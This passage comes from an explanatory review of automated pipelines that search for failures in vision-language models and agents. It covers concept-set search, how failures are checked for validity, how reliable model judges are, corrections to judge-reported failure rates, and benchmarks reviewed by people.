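where f is the observed failure rate and C′ ranges over the sets already chosen at this step. J is the Jaccard similarity, meaning the number of concepts two sets share divided by the number they contain between them. The constant λ decides how much overlap costs.

Suppose a toy version has four concepts, λ = 1 and room for two sets, and that barrier and cyclist did best as single concepts. Adding one concept to each gives five distinct pairs.

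| Pair | Failure rate | Overlap with barrier + fog | Value for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier + fog | 1.0 | – | Chosen first |
| Barrier + green light | 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.47 |
| Barrier + cyclist | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Cyclist + green light | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cyclist + fog | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.07 |

Ranking by failure rate alone would put another barrier scene second. With the overlap penalty, the cyclist at a green light ranks second instead, so the search continues from two different kinds of scene.

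The toy search never tests green light + fog because its first step dropped both concepts. Revelio's second method can still test such sets. It uses half the budget for beam search, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the failure rate of every untried set and how uncertain each prediction is. It chooses the next test by Thompson sampling, randomly drawing plausible failure rates for the sets from the model and testing a set with a high rate in that draw.

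Suppose the model predicts 0.8 ± 0.1 for barrier + cyclist + fog and 0.5 ± 0.3 for green light + fog. A random draw from the first prediction is usually higher, but if the two errors are independent and normally distributed, a draw from the second is higher about one time in six. The search then tests that second combination, which reduces the uncertainty and improves the next choice.

The team's default version of this model predicts with a weighted sum, in which each concept adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so it can't represent two concepts that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Concepts do interact in practice. For instance, adding a traffic cone to an obstruction cut the failure rate from 39.7% to 5.7%. But with a more flexible model, the search found only about half as many failure modes in driving, probably because a few hundred noisy measurements are too few to learn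 interactions from.

The table shows the percentage of the 200 driving sets that counted as failure modes.

| Target | Random sets | Beam search | With Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking | 1.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5 | 42.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0 | 41.0 | 51.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 60.5 |

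Guiding the search helps most when failures are rare. On the three weakest models, random choice finds more than half as many failures as the best search does.

However, in all eight driving comparisons, the sets that each guided method found were less varied than those found by random choice, as measured by how much the sets had in common with each other. This is partly because the guided methods concentrate on places where the target fails, and partly because of how Revelio counts failures. The paper lists five top failure modes that Thompson sampling found for Gemini 3 Flash with medium thinking, and all five combine distant debris with the same simulated town. One contains nothing else, and the others add an intersection, a green light, nearby debris or clear weather. A developer would probably count all five as one failure. Counting only sets that contain no smaller failing set would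 better show how many different problems the search found.

### When a failure mode disappears on a second look

Five pictures are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. If a target's true failure rate on a set is 20%, it will still fail on three or more of five pictures about 6% of the time. Among 200 such sets, about 12 would pass the 60% threshold by luck, and a search that reports its highest scores will report those sets.

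Chaudhary's team therefore tested the top ten failure modes for each method and model on 20 new pictures. In driving, those from Thompson sampling had average failure rates of 94% to 100%. Many failure modes did not hold up in a second set of tests, where the target model had to spot household dangers such as broken glass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on only about 2% of the new pictures when tested with the ten that beam search had ranked highest for it.

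Luck can't explain that last result. At a true failure rate of 2%, three failures out of five should happen about once in 10,000 sets, but the search had reported failure modes in roughly 8% of its sets. Either the first pictures differed systematically from the later ones, or something else about the test changed.

The household pictures may be unreliable because an image generator made them from text descriptions. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 200 of them and found 21 wrong answers by the target. In four of these cases, the picture didn't show what it was supposed to, and in seven the expected answer was debatable, as when a toddler stood near an outlet whose cover was hard to make out. The other ten were clear errors. The driving scenes came from a simulator that places each object at a known distance. When the team simulated the target's chosen actions in 200 scenes, the outcomes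 agreed with the answer key every time.

More pictures per set would also help. In the household tests with Gemini 3 Flash, raising the number from five to ten on the same total budget lowered beam search's share of failure modes from 24.7% to zero. (Elsewhere the paper gives 13.2% for what appears to be the same five-picture setting.) A search that spreads a small budget over many sets will look more productive than one that checks its results, so the number of failure modes is weak evidence without a second test.

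### From the conditions to the cause

A named set of concepts shows a developer when a model fails, but the model can fail for different reasons on two sets with the same failure rate. Chaudhary's team investigated this by adding true-or-false statements about the scene to the question. Gemini 3 Flash recognised a nearby obstruction 97.6% of the time and an intersection 20.9% of the time, yet its failure rate was 27.0% for both kinds of scene. When it fails near an obstruction, it has usually seen the object but chosen the wrong action, while at an intersection it has often missed the intersection itself. The statements may make recognition look better than it is, since a statement about an obstruction can prompt the model to look for one.

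Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, examine the causes of failure as part of the search. Their system, CanTest, tests agents that navigate a building by following instructions such as "walk from the kitchen to the living room". A language model writes the first instructions from lists of the rooms and objects in scanned buildings. CanTest then selects instructions to alter, each with a probability proportional to its feedback score, and makes either a small change that should preserve the failure or a large one that should lead to new failures.

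At each step of a run, CanTest checks four abilities separately:

- For perception, it compares the objects that the agent reports with the output of an image-labelling model.
- For memory, a language model compares the agent's account of its route with a record of what it passed.
- For planning, it measures how far the agent's intended route departs from that of an expert program with a complete map.
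- For decisions, it checks whether the agent's action matches its own plan.

Several abilities can go wrong in one run, because an agent that mistakes a door for a cupboard may then remember, plan and act wrongly too. CanTest tries to find the error that caused the failure and assigns the run only to the ability where that error occurred. The feedback score combines the failure with the error behind it, so exposing a faulty ability counts towards the score as well as making the agent fail.

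Against three navigation agents, CanTest found 23% to 34% more failures than the best of three other search methods. The team also added its own checks to those methods to compare results for each ability. For the agent Mem2Ego, CanTest found an average of 66.1 planning failures and 42.8 memory failures, compared with 39.7 and 26.9 for the next-best method. CanTest found the most failures in all four abilities for all three agents, so its higher total didn't come from exploiting one weak ability.

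The team tested the checks by using their expected outputs to repair failed runs, and 81% to 97% of the runs then succeeded. This is stronger evidence for the checks than for CanTest's identification of which ability caused each failure. A correct route from the expert program would help many lost agents succeed, including those that first went wrong by misreading the scene. A stricter test would also repair an ability that CanTest had not identified as the cause and count how many of the same runs still failed.

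## How can a pipeline know that a failure is real?

A failure is real only if the instruction was valid and the target model's output was wrong. The usual checks are much better at showing that the output was wrong than that the instruction was valid.

### What each check can settle

The table ranks six checks by how well they show that an output was wrong.

| Check | Was the output wrong? | Was the instruction valid? |
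|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Settles it for any goal that the success test covers | Shows at most that the task is possible |
| Bounding box | Settles it for clicks, if the box fits the element | Can't tell |
| Human panel | Usually settles it, though people miss details | The best check available |
| Reference answer | Settles it only if the stored answer is right and no other answer is acceptable | Can't tell |
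| Model judge | Gives an opinion, with an error rate that people can measure | Gives an opinion, often a weaker one |
| Specification of a generated image | Settles it only if the image matches the specification | Settles it only if the image matches the specification |

In the invented run on the Pictures button, for example, the box test counted a click on Shapes as a failure even though the instruction was false.

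Bounding boxes can also hide failures. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan et al., 2026) shows a rectangle around a pair of scissors that includes so much background that a click could miss the scissors and still count as correct. This matters less for buttons, which are mostly rectangular.

A simulator's success test has the same limitation as a box. It can detect whether the milk is in the basket, but if a rewritten instruction describes a different task, the simulator still scores the run against the original one.

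Reference answers are less reliable because someone had to write them, and a question can have more than one good answer. VQA v2, a large set of questions about photographs, collects ten human answers per question and treats the most common one as official. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that for 19% of a sample of 50,000 questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. The same problem arises when the answer is an action. One question that Gupta's team examined asks for the next step in deleting a Lyft account on a phone. The reference answer is to open the Lyft app, but opening the list of all apps first would also work.

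A specification is a description of an image written before the image exists. If a simulator renders the scene, the specification is nearly as good as a measurement. An image generator may leave out requested objects or draw too many of them, so someone has to compare the image with the specification.

Model judges and people can assess any question about any image, including whether the question is valid. People are the better judges, but they also make mistakes. In a test on images with known labels, Guo's annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but rejected no correct ones. Two large human reviews of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right.

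### Why apparent failures collect bad items

As the calculation for the Diagnosis Agent showed, the better the target, the larger the share of apparent failures that come from bad instructions. Odds make the size of this effect easy to see. Let u be the share of invalid items that look like failures and r the target's failure rate on valid items. Then

odds that a reported failure is invalid = odds that any item is invalid × u / r.

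Suppose 10% of the instructions are invalid, so the odds that an instruction is invalid start at 1 to 9, and 90% of the invalid ones look like failures (u = 0.9). If the target gets 10% of the valid instructions wrong (r = 0.1), the ratio u/r is 9 and the odds become 1 to 1, so half of the reported failures are false. If a better target gets only 3% wrong, the ratio is 30 and the odds become 3.3 to 1, so about 77% of the reported failures are false. To keep that share at 10% with r = 0.03, the generator could write at most one invalid instruction for every 270 valid ones.

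Guo measured this effect on ImageNet, where human reviewers have identified the wrong labels. Guo kept only the images that classifiers got wrong, as builders of hard benchmarks often do, and counted how many of them had wrong labels.

| Images kept | Share of all images (%) | Wrong labels among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100 | 11.1 |
| Those that one ResNet-50 classifier gets wrong | about 25 | 28 |
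| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8 | 61 |

These counts imply that about a fifth of the mislabelled images passed the strictest filter, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Many of the correct labels that passed were also questionable, because the image showed several labelled objects. Only 11% of the images that passed showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised, which is what someone building a hard test would want.

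VLMs showed the same pattern on VQA v2. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions, a median of 44% of the questions that one model failed, and 66% of the questions that all six models failed. A disputed answer may still be correct, but it is weak evidence that a model giving a different answer is wrong.

*AdVQA*, a set of questions that people wrote to fool models, is an exception. Only 10.5% of its answers are disputed, fewer than in VQA v2. Its builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid, which probably explains the difference, although Guo had expected the opposite and suggested this reason only afterwards. ImageNet-A, whose builders also had people pick out clear images after the filtering, has about 10% wrong labels, no more than ImageNet. A search can therefore select for failure without ending up with many bad items, provided that people clean up its output.

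The strongest current models have made this problem severe in other fields. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that benchmark faults accounted for 63% of the apparent errors that experts audited. But some remaining failures on old benchmarks are real. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes versions of such benchmarks cleaned so that a perfect score is possible, and models still made real mistakes on them that the bad labels had hidden.

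### How often judges agree with people

*FuzzingRL* uses GPT-4o to judge each answer five times and state its confidence each time. If at least four of the five verdicts agree, and each of those has a stated confidence of at least 0.90, the pipeline accepts the majority verdict. Otherwise a person decides. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 88.12% of the time when its verdicts met these criteria and 61.14% when they didn't.

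The gate helps by sending the least reliable verdicts to people, but about one in eight of the confident verdicts still disagrees with the human verdict. That error rate is tolerable when the target fails a third of the questions. If the target failed only 3% of them and the judge were wrong 12% of the time in both directions, the judge's false alarms would outnumber the real failures it caught by more than four to one, even if every question were valid.

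People also checked the finished questions and found 7.75% unanswerable. Xu's team left these out of its failure rates. If it had counted them all as failures, they would have made up about 20% of the apparent failures for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model the generator was trained against, and about 34% for GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes on the same questions.

Jain and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash had 80% agreement with human judgments on validity, measured on 2,000 questions, and 75% on failure, measured on 1,200. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each question. The team calls this strong agreement.

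The figure for validity is weaker than it looks. Gemini judged about 83% of the trained generator's questions to be valid. If people accepted a similar share, a judge that approved every question without looking would agree with them 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement a with the agreement e that two unrelated judges would reach by chance:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

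κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, e. For validity, e is about 0.72 and κ about 0.28. For failure, where the verdicts split almost evenly, both are about 0.50. So Gemini was probably better at recognising a wrong answer than an invalid question, although its raw agreement with people was higher for validity. These values assume that Gemini gave each verdict about as often as people did, which the paper doesn't report.

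Newer judges still miss many wrong labels. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for wrong labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On ImageNet pictures that had passed a strict filter, 86% of the labels both models rejected were wrong, and they caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found.

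### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

A simple formula can correct the failure rate a judge reports if people have measured how often the judge errs in each direction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

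Let θ be the target's true failure rate, s the share of wrong answers that the judge marks as wrong (its sensitivity), and c the share of right answers that it marks as right (its specificity). The judge then reports a failure rate of

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c).

The first term counts real failures that the judge catches and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

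Jain's team reports a failure rate of 47.58% for its trained generator against the smallest target. The paper gives only the overall agreement of 75%, so suppose that s and c are both 0.75. The corrected rate is then

(0.4758 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.2258 / 0.5 ≈ 45%.

The correction is small here because the reported rate is close to 50%, where missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out. It is much larger at lower rates.

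| Generator and target | Reported failure rate (%) | Corrected rate if s = c = 0.75 (%) | Rates compatible with 75% agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.20 | 14 | 7–57 |
| Trained, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.58 | 45 | 23–73 |
| Trained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.55 | 39 | 20–70 |
| Trained, Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.37 | 9 | 4–54 |

The last column drops the assumption that s and c are equal. If the judge disagrees with people on 25% of the questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 25 points lower, if every disagreement is a false alarm, to 25 points higher, if every one is a missed failure. Publishing s and c separately would make these ranges much narrower, and the 1,200 human labels that Jain's team already had would be enough to estimate both.

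If s and c are equal and have the same value for both generators, training raised the failure rate from 14% to 45%, a larger increase than the paper's reported rise from 32% to 48%. Under the same assumption, the newest target, Qwen3-VL-8B, failed on only about one in eleven valid questions.

The estimate also has more uncertainty than an ordinary percentage. For n judged answers, m₁ human-labelled failures and m₀ human-labelled successes, its variance is approximately

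[p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)².

With s = c = 0.75, the denominator is 0.25, which multiplies the variance by four. If the 1,200 labels were split equally between failures and successes, the 45% would be uncertain by about 5 points either way, even with unlimited test questions. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for one fairly typical judge, it takes about 200 labelled examples to get a 95% interval less than 10 points wide.

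The formula assumes that human labels are correct and that the judge's error rates are the same in the search as in the labelled sample. The second assumption is often false. Guo's two judges wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of the correct labels on random images, but about 11% on images on which classifiers had failed. A team that measured a judge on ordinary questions and then used it on the output of a search would correct too little for the judge's errors.

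A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Gemma 4 31B to judge answers to biology questions. For this judge, s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models identified the wrong one as better, with high confidence. A pipeline that compares target models therefore needs human labels for each of them.

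The correction also doesn't help when the judge finds nothing, because with p = 0 the formula gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a set of conversations with customer-service-style agents in which the judge reported no defects while people confirmed 23.

Even when the correction works, it only estimates how many failures there are. A developer who wants to fix a model needs to know which reported failures are real, and someone has to look at the items to find out.

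### A pipeline with compulsory human review

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires human review. Its pipeline creates images as well as questions, to test whether a VLM describes what is in the picture or what it expects to find there.

A designer writes a short description of a kind of test and rules for the format. GPT-5.4 turns these into specifications, each with prompts for making the image, a question and the right answer. One specification describes a busy warehouse with a roll of masking tape on a shelf, then an edit that replaces the tape with a bagel and changes nothing else. Image generators from Google and Black Forest Labs make the pictures.

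Gemini 3.5 Flash then tries to answer the questions, and the pipeline discards the candidates that Gemini answers correctly. Lan's team states that this step measures difficulty, not validity, since a failed edit or a wrong reference answer would also make Gemini fail. So people examine every remaining candidate. They check that the picture shows what it should, that the edit changed nothing else, that the question is unambiguous and that the answer is right. They can accept the candidate, reject it, correct its question or answer, or mark a faulty part of the image for an image model to redraw.

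The finished test has 1,000 questions about 600 images, divided into four subsets of 100 cases each. Six VLMs from the first half of 2026 had average scores between 17.8% (Grok-4.3) and 31.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

| Subset | What is unusual | Score from random guessing (%) | Mean of six models (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | An unexpected object in a familiar scene | 6.25 | 4.2 | 0–10 |
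| Texture | A familiar object in the wrong material | 6.25 | 41.0 | 28–52 |
| Attribute | The wrong number of parts, such as a chair with five legs | – | 18.3 | 14–26 |
| Language Elicitation | A question about something the picture doesn't show | 25 | 26.8 | 11–58 |

The models did worse on Context than random guessing would. Each case has four yes/no questions: whether the tape and the bagel are visible in the original picture, and whether each is visible in the edited one. A model gets credit only if all four answers are right, and random guessing would produce four right answers (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time.

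The models answered about 63% of the individual questions correctly, so they didn't misread 96% of what they saw. Almost all of the trouble came from asking whether the original object was still visible after the edit. The models got this right only 12% of the time on average, although they noticed the new object 72% of the time. In the warehouse example, a typical model would report both a bagel and a roll of tape.

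According to the team, the models rely on what such a scene usually contains. That is plausible, but an object left in the scene by mistake would produce the same answers, and the filter would keep those cases. Reviewers have to rule this out in deliberately crowded pictures, using a note on where to find the edit. The paper doesn't report how often reviewers agreed with each other or how people scored on the finished questions. Either figure would make the Context result much more convincing.

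The paper gives no exact count of rejected candidates either. Its appendix only estimates what happens to 100 initial candidates for Context. About 50 make Gemini fail, and reviewers accept 30 of these as they are, accept 10 after repair and reject 10. By that estimate, a pipeline without reviewers would have reported many false failures. Reviewing the 50 cases takes only 25 to 50 minutes, but at 30 to 60 seconds per case, reviewers could easily overlook a detail such as a second roll of tape.

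Two other features of the test limit what we can conclude from the low scores. First, the team turned off the models' reasoning and allowed only very short answers. Reasoning can raise scores substantially, as it did on *AgentVQA*, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 38.2% to 55.0%. Second, the team used only 20 edited photographs to check that the generated images weren't causing the failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 6 of them right, or 30%, compared with 26% on the generated images, but the 95% interval for that 30% runs from 15% to 52%.

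### When people reject most of the candidates

*AgentVQA* shows that many flawed questions can remain after models have screened a set. Gupta and colleagues collected questions from 23 existing datasets on web pages, robots, games, first-person video and spatial planning, and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Gemini and Claude models screened them for ambiguity, wrong annotations and implausible answer choices, which removed about 45%. People then rejected about 60% of the rest, leaving about 22% of the original candidates (0.55 × 0.40).

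The 78% includes questions that people rejected for being too easy, and the paper doesn't separate these from the invalid ones. But the reviewers did find ambiguities and wrong annotations that both models had missed. None of these questions came from a search for failures, which would have raised the share of faulty ones further.

The effort seems to have produced a good test, since 12 models ranked in nearly the same order on the spatial planning questions as in *SpatialWorld*, a test in simulated environments (rank correlation 0.895). Carefully reviewed questions can therefore sometimes replace expensive simulator runs for comparing models, though agreement between rankings doesn't prove that any single failure is real.

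### Running a failure again

A valid instruction and a correct check can still give a misleading result if the target's output varies from one run to the next. Suppose a model clicks the wrong place 2% of the time, whatever the wording. A search that tries 50 instructions on one button will see at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

When a model makes a real mistake that the instruction's wording did not cause, a generator that learns from the mistake will keep writing instructions that target a weakness that doesn't exist.

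Rerunning failed instructions exposes most of these cases. The table shows what happens to 1,000 hypothetical instructions when only those that fail the first run are run again, assuming that the two runs are independent.

| Kind of instruction | Number | Chance of failure in each run | Failures in first run | Failures in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 100 | 90% | 90 | 81 |
| Valid and hard for the target | 30 | 90% | 27 | 24 |
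| Valid and easy | 870 | 2% | 17 | fewer than 1 |

The second run removes almost all the chance failures, but invalid instructions fail reliably, so their share of the reported failures rises from 67% to 77%. Repetition can save reviewers some work by showing which failures are stable, but reviewers still have to check whether the instructions are valid.

The second run must also allow the target to answer differently. A model that always picks its most likely output will usually repeat its answer to the same prompt, so the tester can sample several outputs for the same screenshot and instruction, as *ScaleDiag* does, or make a harmless change, such as cropping the screenshot slightly differently.

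*SABRE* hints at how many failures disappear on a second attempt. Reviewers saw only candidates that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong, yet the model got 52% of the finished Texture cases and 26% of the Attribute cases right. Some of the original failures may have been due to chance. Other cases may have become easier when reviewers repaired the image or corrected the answer. The paper doesn't distinguish between the two.

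Guo's 66 classifiers show the opposite outcome. On eight new random crops of each image that all of them had got wrong, they gave the original label only 0.7% of the time. The failures were extremely stable, but most of the original labels were wrong.

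## Must the generator and the judge be stronger than the model tested?

Most of the pipelines described so far use a generator or judge that is larger or newer than the target. Jandial's team used GPT-4.1 against targets with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Jain's team used a judge with 30 billion against targets with 3 to 8 billion. The reason is that a generator has to make out a small detail to write a valid question about it, and a judge has to identify the right answer to recognise a wrong one. A model of equal ability will probably miss whatever the target misses.

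Nobody can test the best available model with a better one. A generator weaker than its target can still find failures, but a weaker judge can work only if it has information that the target lacks.

### A large teacher and a small student

*VisionPsy-Nano* has the simplest design of this kind. The target, called the student, has 460 million parameters. The teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, is nearly 60 times as large and acts as both generator and judge.

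The teacher works from a written catalogue of the student's weaknesses. The team supplied the first 13 entries, such as misreading prices and codes. Each round then has five steps:

1. The program samples 21 images, favouring data sources on which the student has been failing.
2. For each image, the teacher receives a question and answer from the dataset and a summary of the catalogue. It writes up to four probes, each with an expected answer and a label for the weakness it is meant to expose.
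3. The student answers the probes without any special prompting.
4. The teacher looks at the image again and grades the answers together as pass, partial or fail, with a severity from 1 to 5.
5. At the end of the round, the teacher receives the 40 latest failures and rewrites the catalogue, merging, re-ranking or adding entries.

The probability of sampling from source s is

p_s = ε/|S| + (1 − ε) r_s

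where |S| is the number of sources, ε is 0.35, and r_s is the student's recent failure rate on that source, presumably scaled so that the rates add up to 1. With two sources and failure rates of 90% and 30%, the scaled rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and the program draws 66% of its images from the first source and 34% from the second. The fixed share ε keeps it from abandoning the easier source.

Over 300 rounds, the student failed or partly failed 78.3% of the 17,811 graded probes. The catalogue gained 24 new entries, all by round 51, and the next 10,872 graded probes added none. Eight of the 24 were in categories the team's own entries hadn't covered, such as counting and hallucination. Most of the others were more specific versions of known problems, such as misreading stem-and-leaf plots. The loop also made the original entries more concrete. For example, "Misreads prices" became a list of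 observed errors, including reading "S$6" as "56".

The team takes the plateau after round 51 as a sign that the diagnosis was stable. It could also mean that the teacher had stopped generating new kinds of instructions, since the planning step keeps directing it to weaknesses already in the catalogue. The team acknowledges that the loop can't find failures that the teacher can't detect.

The 78.3% also depends on the teacher's judgments on probes it wrote itself. The checks are stricter for training data, where the teacher has to answer each question again from the image alone and give consistent answers across several attempts. Training on the diagnosed weaknesses raised the student's document-reading score from 70.9 to 72.5, while an equal amount of randomly chosen data lowered it to 70.3. This suggests many of the failures were real. However, the training data also included failures from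 existing labelled questions, so the gain can't be credited to the teacher's probes alone.

### From single errors to kinds of failure

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups errors differently. It tests language models without images, alternating between exploring new topics and varying questions that have already led to errors. After the search, it groups the errors into failure modes.

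For each error, GPT-5.2 describes how the target's answer differs from the reference answer. The program embeds this description together with the question. If it embedded only the question, a mistake in chemistry and a mistake in tax law would be far apart even if the target had dropped a minus sign in both. A clustering program finds dense groups of similar errors and leaves the rest unassigned.

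A language model then describes each group from a few typical failures at its centre and some failures at its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly, to show where the weakness stops. If a model fails on sums of six numbers but succeeds on sums of three, "can't add" is too broad a description. *VisionPsy-Nano* uses only failures in its rewriting step, which makes it easier to overstate a weakness, but its catalogue guides the next round of the search.

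Human raters gave ProbeLLM's descriptions average scores of 4.3 to 4.5, apparently out of 5, for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. But between 32% and 50% of the errors, depending on the model tested, were not assigned to any group. Huang and colleagues found more groups for models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86) and take the number of groups as a sign of how varied a model's failures are. With a fixed number of tests, though, a higher error rate means more errors to group, so some of this correlation would be expected even if the failures were no more varied.

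A description of a group is only a hypothesis about why the model fails. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests such hypotheses for agents that carry out tasks on a computer. For example, if an agent computes a total but never saves the report, the system builds at least three new tasks that also require a saved file but use different data or formats. It attributes the error to the agent if the error recurs in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, and to the original task if it recurs in none. The same method could test the Diagnosis Agent's explanations.

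### How strong must the generator be?

Jain's team compared generators with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both trained by reinforcement learning, against three targets.

| Target | Failure rate, 3B generator (%) | Failure rate, 7B generator (%) | Relative increase (%) | Valid failures per 100 questions, 3B | Valid failures per 100 questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.58 | 51.33 | 8 | 40 | 41 |
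| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.55 | 54.25 | 22 | 37 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.37 | 38.97 | 33 | 25 | 33 |

Jain and colleagues report relative increases of about 9%, 21% and 32%, and emphasise that the largest is for the strongest target. The absolute gain is just under 10 percentage points for both the 7B and 8B targets. Against the smallest target, the larger generator hardly helped, because it also wrote more invalid questions.

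A weak generator can hide a weakness in the model tested. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 23.5% of the 3B generator's questions that involved recognising parts of a user interface, and 50.0% of the 7B generator's. However, the larger generator covered slightly fewer skills against every target.

In this experiment, how the generator was trained mattered more than its size. The 3B generator trained by reinforcement learning produced higher failure rates than the 7B generator trained by expert iteration on all three target models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the failure rate was 44.55% with the 3B generator and 31.46% with the 7B generator. The 3B generator also found failures in Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger and newer model.

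In *FuzzingRL*, a trained 7B generator outperformed an untrained 72B one. Its questions still produced a failure rate of 31.26% when Xu and colleagues left the eight question styles out of its prompt, so it had mostly learned what to ask. But when both models had the styles in their prompts, 7.75% of the 7B model's questions were unanswerable, compared with 2.33% of the 72B model's.

Training can teach a small generator where a particular target fails, which is information a larger model also lacks in advance. It is less clear that training can make up for poor vision. A small generator that can't count the items on crowded shelves can still learn that a target miscounts them, as long as something else supplies the right answer.

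ProbeLLM's results show why a high failure rate alone doesn't prove that a generator is good. GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 46% on questions written by Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, and 32% on questions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 56% and 31%. Huang's team concludes that the method works with different generators and improves with stronger ones, but here the weaker generator's questions led to more errors. Llama may have written harder questions, or more questions with wrong reference answers. The paper's human checks don't compare the two generators, so they can't show which explanation is right.

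### Why an unaided judge must be better than the target

Suppose a judge has only the image and the question. It works out its own answer and marks the target wrong whenever the two answers differ. Let a be the share of questions the judge answers correctly and b the share the target answers correctly. If their mistakes are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, the precision of the search is

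(1 − b) / ((1 − b) + b(1 − a)).

The first term in the denominator counts real failures, and the second counts questions that the target got right and the judge got wrong. If the target and the judge are each right 90% of the time, the precision is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53%. If the judge is right only 80% of the time, the precision drops to 36%. To reach 90% precision against this target, which is wrong on one question in ten, the judge could be wrong on only about one in 80.

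The formula is a rough guide, because checking a proposed answer can be easier than finding one. Real models also share some wrong answers, and the judge misses those failures. But by this formula, if the judge were only as good as the target, nearly half of the failures it reported would be its own mistakes, so the judge needs to be better than the target.

### How accurate are current judges?

Researchers have tested multimodal judges systematically since *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes as the first step in measuring them. In the usual test, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. On *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the best judges at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were right in 72% of cases.

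*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, producing mixed text and images, and reasoning about images. It includes only pairs on which human experts largely agreed.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts' choice (%) |
|---|---|
| People | over 90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75–80 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66–75 |
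| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 59 |
| Random choice | 50 |

GPT-4o, the judge in *FuzzingRL* and Q-DIG, did only a little better than chance at choosing the better of two edited images. That choice is partly a judgment of quality, so the scores don't measure how often these models would misjudge a simple answer about a photograph. They are also about a year old, and newer judges are probably better.

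Special training can improve judges a lot. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 85.6% on the first *Multimodal RewardBench* for a trained judge, 13 to 15 points above the proprietary models in its comparison. But some trained judges lead because they saw test items during training. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in another benchmark, VL-RewardBench, also appear in a common training set. Judges trained on that set scored 80% on the shared pairs, against 60% to 64% for models that had never seen them, but had no lead on the remaining pairs.

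Overall scores also hide the errors that matter most in a search for visual failures. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, planted 40 kinds of error in more than 4,000 outputs and had four VLM judges evaluate them. The judges missed more than half of the errors of some kinds. They had particular trouble with spatial errors and with wrong combinations of objects and attributes, and they often didn't penalise claims that contradicted the image.

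Smaller judges do worse. In *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of assistance for visually impaired people, three open judges with 16 billion parameters or fewer were between 15% and 23% accurate on responses with one planted error. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives examples of small judges awarding high scores to fluent answers with wrong counts, colours or positions. A small judge may therefore miss a target's wrong answer if it is confident and well written.

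Judges do better when they answer narrow questions. *KnowVis* (2026) splits the evaluation of a generated image into separate questions, and its judge agrees with people on most kinds of question. Agreement is lowest, at 71%, on the traits of people or things in one category, and most of the other low figures are for questions about relations or about which attributes belong to which objects.

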